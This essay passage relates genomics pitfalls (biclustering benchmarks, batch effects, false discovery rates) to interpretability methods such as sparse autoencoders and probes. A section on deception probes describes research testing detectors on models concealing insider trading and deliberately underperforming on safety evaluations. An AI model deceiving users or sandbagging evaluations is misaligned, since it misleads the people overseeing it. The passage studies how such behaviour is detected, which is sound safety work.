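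Padilha and Campello compared 17 methods on 4,080 artificial datasets and 62 real ones. FABIA was tried on six kinds of planted bicluster and recovered only one, blocks with raised values. Even when the researchers tested each method mainly on the patterns it could find, none did well in all five scenarios, which varied the noise, the number and size of the biclusters, and two forms of overlap. Overlap caused the most trouble. Two methods, BiBit and Bimax, coped well with it, but the researchers had given them the correct number of rows and columns in each block. They had also given the true number of biclusters to the methods that needed it. A biologist with a new dataset wouldn't know the size or number of the biclusters in advance.

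The scoring rules also affected the results. An earlier comparison concluded that no method could separate heavily overlapping biclusters. In that test, a filter removed any bicluster that shared more than 25% of its entries with one already selected. The true biclusters shared 36%, so the filter would have removed correct biclusters.

The correct biclusters in real data are unknown, so Padilha and Campello checked whether the genes in each bicluster overlapped with lists of genes known to share a function. Across 27 datasets, about 82% of FABIA's biclusters overlapped significantly with at least one list from one database, compared with about 20% for Cheng and Church's method. With a second database, FABIA's share was about 32%. Plaid, another method, reached 100% with the first database but found no biclusters in two datasets.

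This check is a weak test of whether a method chose the right samples. The OPSM algorithm looks for genes that rank a set of samples in the same order, and it produced some of the most significant overlaps. But those biclusters usually contained only two to four samples. Three samples have six possible orders, so about 1,000 of 6,000 unrelated genes would share any given order.

Nicholls and Wallace tested eight biclustering methods on harder artificial data than earlier comparisons had used. Those comparisons had often planted one to five biclusters, while most of Nicholls and Wallace's tables had 20 and some had up to 400. All eight methods generally performed poorly when there were many genes or many biclusters. On real data from several mouse tissues, the methods rarely found biclusters that spanned tissues, because the differences between tissues dominated. They did find biclusters that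 spanned cell types in human data from blood cells, whose types are more closely related.

These benchmarks suggest that researchers should test an interpretability method on large numbers of overlapping features before relying on it. Sparse autoencoders can also miss planted features. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, they missed most of them despite reconstructing the data fairly well.

### Groups in data without groups

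Planted biclusters test whether a method can find structure that exists, but researchers also need to know what the method returns when there is none. Cancer researchers often use consensus clustering to look for tumour subtypes. They repeatedly draw a large share of the samples, such as 80%, divide them into K groups, and record how often each pair of samples ends up in the same group. If the same samples keep ending up together, the groups look real.

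Stable groups can appear without any real divisions, though. Suppose the samples lie evenly along a line and the researcher asks for two groups. The best place to cut is always near the middle, so almost every pair of samples is either always together or always apart. Consensus clustering similarly divides a simulated square grid of 100 samples into four very stable groups, because the corners fix where the divisions fall.

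Correlations between genes spread samples out more in some directions than in others, which makes the samples easier to divide into clusters. A fair null comparison has to keep those correlations. One way is to apply principal component analysis to a real expression table, replace the samples' scores on each component with random draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and rebuild the table. For 202 samples of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, this produces artificial tumours with realistic gene correlations and no subtypes. Consensus clustering still divided a typical artificial table into four groups that looked as distinct as the four subtypes researchers had reported in the real one. Divisions into two and three groups also looked convincing.

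Glioblastoma may still have subtypes, since the real table had more structure than the artificial ones on two other measures. But earlier evidence had raised doubts about how clear they are. In *Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?* (2011), Marko, Quackenbush and Weil easily separated glioblastomas from kidney and liver tumours, but when they clustered 340 glioblastomas on their own, the groups matched none of eight clinical characteristics, including survival.

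Seeing the same pattern in a second dataset does not establish that the groups are real if researchers chose the genes using the first. In one of the artificial tables, 551 genes best distinguished the four groups. The same genes produced four similar blocks in nine other artificial tables, none of which contained groups, because the genes were correlated with one another in every table.

*M3C*, a revised form of consensus clustering, compares the real data with simulated data at each number of groups, K. Its developers found that the original procedure was biased towards larger K, and they identified two published cases in which researchers had reported structure without significant support.

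With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher similarly chooses the number of latents, and training fits directions for them whether or not the network has that many features. When autoencoders divide a gradual property such as token position into ranges, two training runs might agree on the boundaries, as consensus clustering does on the line, even if the network doesn't treat the ranges as separate.

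### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Interpretability researchers have found that an autoencoder's size and sparsity affect its latents in several ways. In feature splitting, a single latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several in a larger one. Suppose a layer's activations are (4, 1) on Python code and (4, −1) on JavaScript, and the two languages are equally common. With only one latent for both, the best direction is (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1 on every token. With two latents, one for each language, the error is zero and still only one latent fires per token. The larger autoencoder then has no general latent for code, although the network may use "code" as a variable.

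If the researcher allows two active latents per token, an autoencoder with three latents could use one for code in general and the others for the languages. Whether a latent for code appears can therefore depend on the settings. FABIA partly guards against splitting, since Hochreiter preferred uncorrelated factors to greater sparsity to avoid dividing one bicluster into two. But this would not prevent splitting code by language, because FABIA measures correlation by the average product of two factors, which is zero for latents that never fire together.

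In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a less obvious problem, which they called absorption. They found latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter but failed on particular words. Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", along perpendicular directions *u* and *v*. Its activations are *u* on other S-words and *u* + *v* on "short". An autoencoder with latents for *u* and *v* activates both on "short", each with a value of 1, so the activity penalty is proportional to 2. If the second latent points along *u* + *v* instead, it can reconstruct "short" without the first latent, with a value of √2. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours the second solution.

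The first latent now fires on words that start with S, except "short". Someone using it as a detector will see it work on nearly every example, and the reconstruction error won't reveal the exception. This would be a serious weakness in a latent meant to detect something dangerous.

Hedging, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2025, arises when there are too few latents. Suppose *u* is present on every token in a collection, *v* joins it on 40% of them, and only one latent is available. If that latent points along *u*, the average squared error is 0.4. If it points along *u* + 0.5*v*, the error falls to 0.2, which is the minimum. The latent therefore includes some of *v* even on tokens without *v*. Singular value decomposition mixes correlated causes in the same way, and with a single latent it gives the same direction.

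More latents reduce hedging, because each feature can have its own latent, but they also allow more splitting and absorption. There may be no dictionary size that avoids all three.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

Sparsity is enough to determine the answer under some conditions. Suppose first that the directions are known, at most *k* latents are active on each token and the reconstruction is exact. The latent values are then unique if every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent, which means that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two different sets of latent values produced the same activations, their differences would be non-zero for at most 2*k* latents, and the directions of those latents, weighted by the differences, would add up to zero, which contradicts linear independence.

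In practice researchers also have to learn the directions, so they also need data in which the features occur in enough different combinations. The word "short" does not meet this condition, because *v* never appears without *u*. The activations therefore determine the plane that contains both directions, but not the direction of *v* within it. More text would not help, since "short" always starts with S. Such dependencies are common in language. For example, every poodle is also a dog.

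Real autoencoders also don't reconstruct their inputs exactly. If some error is allowed, solutions that the theory would rule out may fit almost as well as the true one. Sparsity does narrow the choice of solutions compared with singular value decomposition, where components with equal singular values can be rotated freely.

### Sparse groups of neurons

Biclustering suggests that interpretability methods could also require each component to involve only a few neurons. Researchers had tried related methods before sparse autoencoders became popular. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) includes clustering neurons and factorising their activations in its main comparison of techniques, but not biclustering.

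Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, come close to it. They take the activation matrix A of an MLP layer and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group of neurons, and the algorithm keeps only the column's largest weights. Y is nonnegative and records how strongly each group contributes to each token. The groups are therefore sparse across neurons, whereas the latents of a sparse autoencoder are sparse across tokens but not neurons. Y also shows directly which tokens helped to form a group.

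Shafran and colleagues extracted between 100 and 400 groups of neurons per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. A language model described each group from the texts that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better on average, but this is an easy test to pass because even a small difference counts. In a fairer comparison, the neuron groups scored better than sparse autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data. They scored about as well as much larger public autoencoders.

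The groups also overlapped, which a method that forms separate clusters would miss. The days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day had some of its own. When Shafran and colleagues applied the factorisation to the groups themselves, those for Python and JavaScript merged into one for programming, the reverse of feature splitting. This may reflect a hierarchy in the network, but the glioblastoma simulations are a reason for caution, because a method set to form fewer, broader groups will usually return some. Repeating the procedure on artificial groups with the same correlations as the real ones but no hierarchy would show how much of the pattern comes from the method.

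## Batch effects: technical differences mistaken for findings

A batch effect is a difference between groups of measurements that comes from how researchers made them, not from what they are studying. Many microarray platforms took fewer than 24 samples at a time, so a study of several hundred patients could stretch over weeks, with new deliveries of chemicals and different staff. Such changes can create patterns in an expression matrix that are strong and stable but don't come from the cells.

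Careful work reduces batch effects but does not eliminate them. In *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016) describe their own experiments, which used the same laboratory, operator and reagents throughout, with controlled temperature and humidity. Batch effects still accounted for up to 40% of the variance. In nine public datasets from several technologies, between 32% and 99.5% of the measured quantities varied with the date or group in which a laboratory had processed the samples.

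### A model of one measurement

Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, set out the model behind ComBat, a popular correction method. For one gene in one sample, it is

measurement = gene mean + condition effect + batch shift + scaled noise

y = α + xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the gene's overall mean, x is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and β is the effect of the illness. The shift γ moves all the gene's readings in a batch up or down, and δ stretches or shrinks the random variation ε.

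Both γ and δ differ from gene to gene, so making the samples equally bright overall is not enough to remove the batch effect. Oytam and colleagues give the extreme example of a fault that gives every gene the reading of the gene before it. The values would all be wrong, but their overall distribution would stay the same. In a bladder cancer study, the healthy samples still clustered perfectly by processing date after standard normalisation.

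Suppose a laboratory processes every ill patient in batch 1 and every healthy patient in batch 2. A gene's average expression is α + β + γ₁ in the ill patients and α + γ₂ in the healthy ones, where α is the baseline, β is the effect of the illness, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the batch shifts. The difference between the averages is β + (γ₁ − γ₂). A difference of 2 could come entirely from the illness, entirely from the batches, or from an illness effect of 5 and batch shifts that differ by −3. More patients in the same two batches would make the estimate of the total difference more precise but would not separate the illness effect from the batch shifts. If each batch contains both ill and healthy patients, the shift cancels out when the laboratory compares patients within a batch.

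The earlier example of four genes measured on Monday and Tuesday had one ill patient on each day, which is why singular value decomposition could separate the day from the disease. If both ill patients had come on Tuesday, the values would be (−4, −4, 4, 4) for genes 1 and 2 and (−2, −2, 2, 2) for genes 3 and 4. All four genes would then seem to rise with the disease, even though the disease lowers two of them.

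### Gene expression in Europeans and Asians

In 2007, Richard Spielman and colleagues used microarrays to compare laboratory-grown cells from people of European and Asian ancestry, and reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in expression. *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (Akey, Biswas and colleagues, 2007) used the dates in the raw file headers to show that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006.

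Akey and colleagues estimated how many genes differed from the excess of small p-values, a less conservative method than counting the genes that pass a strict threshold. They ran four comparisons:

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| Europeans and Asians | 78% |
| Processing years | 94% |
| Europeans and Asians, controlling for year | 0% |
| Processing years, Europeans only | 79% |

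The last row is the most informative, because ancestry can't explain a difference among Europeans. Ancestry and year coincided almost completely, so controlling for the year also removed most of any population difference. The 0% therefore does not show that the populations are the same. Akey and colleagues made this point and described the bias as uncorrectable.

Spielman and his co-author Vivian Cheung conceded that population and processing date were confounded, and that they had not randomised the processing of the cell lines by population as their paper had said. But they stood by their findings, citing another group's study and their own genetic evidence. For the genes with the strongest evidence of control by nearby DNA variants, differences in the frequency of those variants largely explained the differences in average expression between populations. Akey and colleagues had already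 warned that any variant whose frequency differs between batches will also correlate with processing date. An association between variant and expression within a single population would largely avoid this problem.

Later studies suggest that population differences exist but involve far fewer than 78% of genes. *Transcriptome Sequencing from Diverse Human Populations Reveals Differentiated Regulatory Architecture* attributes about 25% of the variation in expression among 45 people to population, but reports few genes that differ systematically. The review *Transcriptome variation in human populations and its potential application in forensics* describes a comparison of 20 European and Chinese cell lines that found modest differences in just over 400 genes. Both studies were too small to detect many weak effects.

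The data from 2007 also show that batches can change the correlations between genes. After analysts gave every gene the same mean and variance in each year's samples, some pairs had a significant positive correlation in one year and a significant negative one in another. This happened much less often when they shuffled the year labels. A search for modules or biclusters could therefore pick up batches even after this correction.

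### Tissues of mice and humans

Biologists generally expect gene activity in a mouse liver to resemble that in a human liver more than that in a mouse brain. In 2014, the Mouse ENCODE Consortium reported that samples clustered mainly by species rather than by tissue. If this were right, it would cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease. The researchers knew that different laboratories had produced the older mouse and human data, so they relied on new data from 13 tissues of each species, which one laboratory had processed with a single protocol.

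Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed the sequencing design from the sequencing machines' identifiers in the data files. The laboratory had sequenced the 26 samples in five batches, and only one batch contained both species. Before correcting for batch, they also found that the samples clustered by species. After they corrected for batch with ComBat, the samples clustered by tissue, and differences between species first appeared in the sixth principal component, which accounted for 6% of the variance.

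The corrected result is weak evidence that tissue matters more than species, because removing the batch effect also removed most of the species effect. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledged this and called the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong". They admitted that they found clustering by tissue more intuitive and would have accepted an analysis showing it more readily. Their stronger argument for tissue came from earlier, independent studies. Vence reported in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, one of the original authors, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected his team's results.

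In both cases, the critics could discover the problem only because machines had recorded dates or run numbers that the papers did not discuss.

### Balanced designs and statistical corrections

The most reliable remedy is to spread every condition evenly across the batches before measuring anything. Batch effects then cannot be mistaken for a difference between conditions, but they still add variation within each condition, which hides weaker effects. Oytam and colleagues point out that this added variation also distorts the ranking of genes by p-value, because batches affect some genes more than others. Researchers therefore often correct for batch effects even when the conditions are balanced.

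ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced in 2007, estimates each gene's shift and scale in each batch and removes them. With only a few samples per batch, one gene's estimate is unreliable, so ComBat pools information across genes. Suppose four samples suggest a shift of 3 for one gene, while the average shift in that batch is 1. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the true shifts vary between genes with a variance of 0.25, the pooled estimate is

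(4 × 0.25 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (4 × 0.25 + 1) = 2

With 40 samples, the estimate would be about 2.8, because the gene's own data would count for more. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six programs and found that ComBat did best on most measures. ComBat was still among the most widely used methods in 2026, according to *A novel batch effect correction framework for robust integration of high-variance data* (Liu, Du and colleagues).

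ComBat requires a batch label for each sample, but the recorded date is often only a stand-in for the real cause, such as ozone in the air. Leek and Storey (2007) introduced surrogate variable analysis for unknown sources of variation. The method removes the condition's estimated effect from the data, finds strong patterns in what remains, and adds them to the model as if they were recorded variables. These patterns may also be biological, such as differences in how fast the cells were dividing, and whether to remove them depends on the research question.

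Each method can remove too much. Oytam and colleagues tested ComBat on one dataset with a strong batch effect and another with little sign of one. It removed 48% of the variance from the first and 49% from the second. Their own method, Harman, removed 37% and 17% at its usual setting. The amount ComBat removed clearly did not increase with the size of the batch effect, though the variance it removed was not necessarily biological, and Oytam and colleagues had a reason to favor their own method.

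ComBat's correction of a sample also depends on the other samples in the collection. Zhang and colleagues note that adding a new batch changes the corrected values of the old samples, which can alter the list of genes in a diagnostic test. They recommend choosing one batch as a fixed reference and adjusting later batches to match it.

Newer methods still have the same basic limitation. *Revisiting batch effect correction* (Harrar and Shaham, 2026) still calls the problem ill-defined. It proves that a neural network can recover the biological state under ideal conditions, but the proof assumes that biology and batch are independent. That assumption did not hold in the population study, where knowing the year was almost enough to know a person's ancestry.

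### How a correction can invent differences

Many real studies fall between a balanced design and a completely confounded one. Suppose batch 1 has nine ill patients and one healthy patient, and batch 2 has one ill patient and nine healthy ones. A correction that ignores the illness and gives both batches the same mean would remove much of the real signal. If the illness raises a gene's expression by 1 and there is no batch effect, the batch means are 0.9 and 0.1 above the healthy level. Subtracting these means shrinks the difference between ill and healthy patients from 1 to 0.36.

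If the program is told who is ill, it can estimate both effects together and remove only the batch shift. In 2016, Vegard Nygaard and colleagues warned that this can exaggerate the evidence for differences in unbalanced studies. In the example, patients can be compared fairly only within batches, and each batch has only one patient in one of the two groups. The standard error of the illness effect is therefore about 0.75 times the standard deviation of the noise. An ordinary t-test would treat the corrected table as ten ill and ten healthy patients from a single batch, for which the standard error would be only 0.45 times the standard deviation. It would therefore flag about 24% of unaffected genes instead of the intended 5%.

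The test should instead include batch as a variable, so that it accounts for the uncertainty in the shifts. Doing so shows that the study's 20 patients provide only about as much information as two balanced groups of 3.6 patients each.

Nygaard and colleagues illustrated the problem with data from a study by the company Immuneering. Immuneering's *Letter to the Editor response* (2016) reports that ComBat led to more than 1,000 differing probesets (sets of spots that measure one gene), while Nygaard's method found 11. The company replied that this low number depended heavily on data preparation, and that several other methods, including some designed for unbalanced studies, found far more.

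But a longer list can also come from a test whose p-values are too small, so it isn't evidence of a better method. A more informative check would be to shuffle the treatment labels within each batch, repeat the correction and the test, and count how many probesets still pass.

*Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* (Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur, 2016) describes a similar bias in surrogate variable analysis. By chance, the measured averages of two groups are often further apart than the true averages. If the method removes variation around the measured averages, the samples in each group cluster more closely around them, and the groups look easier to tell apart than they are. Hornung and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing each sample's true label with probabilities predicted by a model that was not trained on that sample's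 batch.

The best-known recent failure involved sequencing data, though not measurements of gene expression. In 2020, Gregory Poore and colleagues searched DNA and RNA sequences from tumours and blood for traces of microbes. They reported that classifiers using these traces could distinguish 33 types of cancer with almost perfect accuracy. In 2023, Abraham Gihawi and colleagues found that many of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human. They also found that the normalisation had given each type of cancer an artificial signature, even for microbes with no detected sequences, so the classifiers could identify the type of cancer from values that had originally been zero. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

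A common adjustment for the total number of sequences in a sample can make a row of zeros informative. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the software adds half a count, then converts the result to counts per million. A zero becomes log₂(0.5) = −1 in a sample with one million sequences and log₂(0.125) = −3 in a sample with four million. If a laboratory sequenced one cancer more deeply than another, these values alone are enough to distinguish the two.

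### Prompts as batches

In neural networks, the closest counterparts to batches are properties of the text that researchers did not mean to study, such as the template around a question, the source, length or wording of a passage, and the position of the token they examine. This analogy is based on the form of the data, and it has an important limit. A batch shift in a gene's reading is an error that a perfect laboratory would avoid, but a difference between two templates is part of what the network computed, so there are no template-free activations to recover.

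But the risk of confounding is the same. Suppose 90% of the deceptive answers in a collection come from role-play prompts and 90% of the honest answers come from ordinary chats. A probe that detects role-play will be 90% accurate without detecting deception. It will also score about 90% on new examples from the same collection, so the usual test on held-out data won't reveal the problem.

The average of a text's activations can depend on the text's length. As described earlier, some models have huge activations at the first token of a text. If one coordinate is 1,000 there and close to zero elsewhere, its average is about 100 over a text of 10 tokens and about 20 over a text of 50. A probe trained on averaged activations can then use that coordinate as a direct measure of length.

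### When the most prominent property is not the truth

The problem is worse for methods that work without labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find what a model "knows" without telling the probe which answers are correct. They write each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

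loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalizes outputting 0.5 for everything. A probe could make both terms small by detecting the word "yes", so Burns and colleagues first subtract each version's average activations from its activations. This is the simplest kind of batch correction, with the final word as the batch.

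In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For example, if a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention a banana, and the reverse for all other questions, both terms of the loss are zero. The same holds for any property that some questions have and others lack. The proof does not guarantee that a simple probe can find such a solution in a real network, so they also ran experiments. When they added one of two random words to the end of each film review, many probes sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether they were positive or negative. When a character called Alice gave an opinion in the prompt, probes tended to track her opinion.

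The random words were unrelated to whether a review was positive, so the design was balanced in that respect. This balance would protect a probe trained on correct labels, because the words would not help predict those labels, but it does not protect a method that searches for the most prominent contrast. Similarly, processing one ill and one healthy patient on each day did not stop the day from being the largest component of the four-gene table.

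### Dictionaries and their training text

Sparse autoencoders are also trained without labels, and the choice of training text affects which latents they learn. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues studied the direction in a small chat model associated with refusing harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other text, could not describe this direction well with a few latents, but those trained on chatbot conversations did better.

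This can happen because the training loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose a latent for refusal would lower the squared error by 50 on one token in 100,000, while another latent would lower it by 1 on one token in 100. The refusal latent would lower the average error by 0.0005 and the other by 0.01, so training an autoencoder with a limited number of latents will favour the second. In a collection where refusals are 100 times as common, the refusal latent would lower the average error by 0.05, and training would favour it instead.

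A dictionary's dependence on its training text is closer to a sampling problem than a batch effect. A biologist who measures only liver and muscle will not find the genes that distinguish types of brain cell, even if the measurements are accurate. Similarly, if a dictionary has no latent for a feature, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks the feature. Two dictionaries trained on different text may also differ even if neither contains a technical error.

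### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers often train probes for truth on simple statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Truth is confounded here with how often the words occur together. "Paris is not in Japan" separates the two, because it is true even though "Paris" and "Japan" occur together less often than "Paris" and "France". Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that probes trained on plain statements generalised badly to negated ones.

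Tests on larger models in 2025 gave more encouraging results. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set used instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another used simple role-play scenarios. They tested the probes in different situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Their probe ranked a random deceptive response above a random honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. When set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

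A probe's success in a new situation is much better evidence than its success on more examples of the old one, but it does not rule out a confounder that both situations share. For example, prompts that lead a model to deceive usually give it a reason to do so, so the probe might detect the reason instead of the deception.

Results also depend on the kind of lie. In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues assembled *Liars' Bench*, seven datasets of lies and honest responses from four models, with 72,863 examples in total. The detectors they tested, including probes, consistently failed on some types of lie. They had particular trouble when the conversation alone did not show whether the model was lying, because a detector then cannot rely on suspicious wording and has to use what the model believes.

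### What balanced prompts can fix

Interpretability researchers can balance prompts far more easily than biologists can balance samples. They can put the same 1,000 true and false statements, matched for length, into each of ten templates. They can also measure a template's effect directly by comparing the activations for the same statement in two templates. Biologists can do the equivalent by dividing one blood sample between two batches, but each sample contains a limited amount of blood.

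Another check is to train the probe on nine templates and test it on the tenth. Hornung and colleagues hold out whole batches in the same way, because ordinary cross-validation can put samples from one batch in both the training and test data, which makes predictions look more reliable than they are.

If the prompts already exist and are unbalanced, researchers can try a correction instead. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, changes activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property, such as the template, from them. But if every deceptive answer uses one template and every honest answer uses another, the labels for template and deception are identical, just as ancestry and year almost were. Removing all linear information about the template then also removes all linear information about deception.

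Correcting by averages is also awkward for a probe that monitors a model in use, because the average depends on which other conversations are in the collection, and the monitor may receive only one at a time. Fixing the average in advance, as with the reference batch that Zhang and colleagues recommend, keeps the scores comparable, but the average may no longer suit the conversations people have with the model.

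Balancing a dataset protects only against differences that researchers thought to balance. A laboratory can also protect against unknown batch effects by assigning samples to batches at random, because any patient's sample can go into any batch. Interpretability researchers can assign templates to statements at random, but they cannot randomly assign which responses are deceptive, because that depends on the model's own behaviour. Deceptive responses may always differ from honest ones in other ways, such as how much planning they require.

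A balanced set of templates also doesn't guarantee that there is one direction for truth. Modeling a measurement as the sum of a condition effect and a batch shift assumes that the condition has the same effect in every batch. But a network may represent truth differently in a quiz question and in a line of fiction. A probe trained on both would then learn a compromise between two directions, and its average accuracy could hide that it works well on only one kind of text. Reporting accuracy separately for each template would reveal this.

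## Testing thousands of components at once

Balancing the prompts does not prevent associations that arise by chance. Suppose a researcher tests each of the 32,768 latents in a sparse autoencoder for a link with a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Even if no latent is related to the label, about 5% of them, or roughly 1,638, will have a p-value below 0.05. Anyone who reads through them will find several that seem to make sense, such as one that fires on exclamation marks.

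### Two kinds of error rate

The cautious response is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting even one false finding. *Harnessing the complexity of gene expression data from cancer* gives the formula for *t* independent tests at a threshold α when there are no real effects:

1 − (1 − α)ᵗ

With 300 independent tests at a threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false positive is already 95% when there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so keeping that chance to at most 5% across the 32,768 latents requires a p-value below about 0.0000015 for each one. The correction works no matter how the tests are correlated, but it misses many real effects.

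In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of false findings among the findings reported. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit, equal to the rank times the chosen level, divided by the number of tests. Take ten p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.031, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At a level of 0.05, the limits for the first six are:

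| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

With the Bonferroni correction, the researcher keeps two findings. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit, which is the fifth, and keeps that finding and the four with smaller p-values. With no correction, the researcher would keep six.

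The limits come from estimating what share of the findings are false. If none of the ten effects were real, a threshold of 0.024 would let through 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false findings on average. Five p-values pass that threshold, so the estimated false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. At a threshold of 0.031, it would be 0.31/6, or 5.2%, which is too high because it is just above 5%.

### How expression studies came to use false discovery rates

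Geneticists searching chromosomes for a disease gene usually limited the family-wise error rate, because they expected one or very few locations to be real and a single false lead could waste a lot of time. In a microarray study, hundreds of genes might really differ between two groups, and biologists could tolerate some false leads. *Large-scale Hypothesis Testing and FDRs*, a textbook chapter, describes microarrays as many statisticians' introduction to large-scale data analysis.

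In *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, Storey and Tibshirani (2003) looked at four studies that had tried to strike this balance with p-value thresholds. Three of the four used at least four different thresholds, which made their results hard to interpret. One study compared breast tumours with mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. At a threshold of 0.001, it found 51 of 3,226 genes, about three of which would be expected to be false positives. The researchers then tightened the threshold to 0.0001 and concluded that only 9 to 11 genes differed between the two types of tumour.

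Storey and Tibshirani reanalysed 3,170 of these genes in 15 tumours. To calculate p-values, they shuffled the tumour labels 100 times and compared each gene's score with all 317,000 scores from the shuffled data. They also estimated how many genes did not differ between the groups. The p-values of such genes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5 belong to these genes, so about as many of their p-values should lie below 0.5. Storey and Tibshirani therefore doubled the count above 0.5 and estimated that 67% of the genes did not differ.

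Benjamini-Hochberg in effect assumes 100%, so it overestimates the number of false findings. At an FDR of 5%, it selected 88 genes, while the method using the 67% estimate selected 160, of which about eight would be false. Two of the ten p-values above are greater than 0.5, so by the same reasoning we would estimate that four variables are unrelated and keep six findings. However, ten p-values are far too few for a reliable estimate.

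An FDR of 5% applies to the whole list, not to each gene on it. Storey and Tibshirani's p-values imply about one false positive among the top 47 genes and about seven among the next 112. A biologist who follows up only the genes near the bottom of the list therefore faces a false-positive risk higher than 5%.

### Correlated genes and unstable counts

Storey and Tibshirani assumed that genes vary together in small groups, such as the genes in one biological pathway, and that the groups are roughly independent. A batch effect can violate this assumption by shifting thousands of genes at once.

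Suppose 10,000 genes have no relation to a disease. On average, 500 of them will have p-values below 0.05, whether or not the genes are correlated. If the genes are independent, the number will fall between about 457 and 543 in 95% of studies. If they form 100 groups of 100 perfectly correlated genes, all the genes in a group will have the same p-value, and a count anywhere from 100 to 900 would not be unusual.

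*Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing* (Efron, 2007) analyses how correlation changes the spread of the test scores. The scores of unaffected genes may spread more widely than the theory predicts in one study and less widely in another. If their standard deviation is 1.2 instead of the predicted 1, about 1,020 of the 10,000 genes pass the threshold, compared with only about 140 if it is 0.8. A correction that is right on average across studies can therefore be badly wrong for the one study a researcher has.

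In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025), Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues simulated data with no real effects and shuffled the labels of real datasets, so any finding would be false. With an FDR limit of 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg correctly reported nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, but in some of the others it reported as many as 20% of all the variables. In data on about 65 strongly correlated small molecules in urine, it sometimes reported about 85% of them.

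The procedure makes the swings larger because its p-value limit loosens as the list grows. With 10,000 genes, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.000005, but if 2,000 genes have small p-values together, the limit for the last of them is 0.01. When genes are correlated, hundreds of them can all be false positives, so a long list is weaker evidence than biologists may assume.

Benjamini-Hochberg is the default in three popular programs for expression data, DESeq2, edgeR and limma. Kanduri and colleagues recommend the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure as a compromise. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where *m* is the number of tests. This sum is about 11 for 32,768 latents. For the list of ten p-values it is 2.9, and the procedure keeps only one finding, even fewer than Bonferroni. They also suggest shuffling the labels many times and checking how often the analysis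 returns a list as long as the real one. Latents can be correlated too, for example when several fire throughout passages on the same topic, and shuffling is easy to do with them.

A researcher can also limit the chance that a particular list of findings contains too many false ones, instead of limiting the average across lists. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses about 10,000 latents to find differences between groups of texts, such as survey answers from people who did or did not receive some information. Its tests limit the probability of *k* or more false findings, for a chosen *k*. An extension limits the probability that the share of false findings exceeds a chosen value. The method estimates correlations between the tests from the data, so it can be less strict than Bonferroni, but its guarantees are only approximate in finite samples.

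### Knockoff copies of latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies another method from genetics and statistics, knockoffs, to latents. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each copy has the same correlations with the other originals as its own original does. Software generates the copies without using the labels, so they contain no information about the labels that the originals lack.

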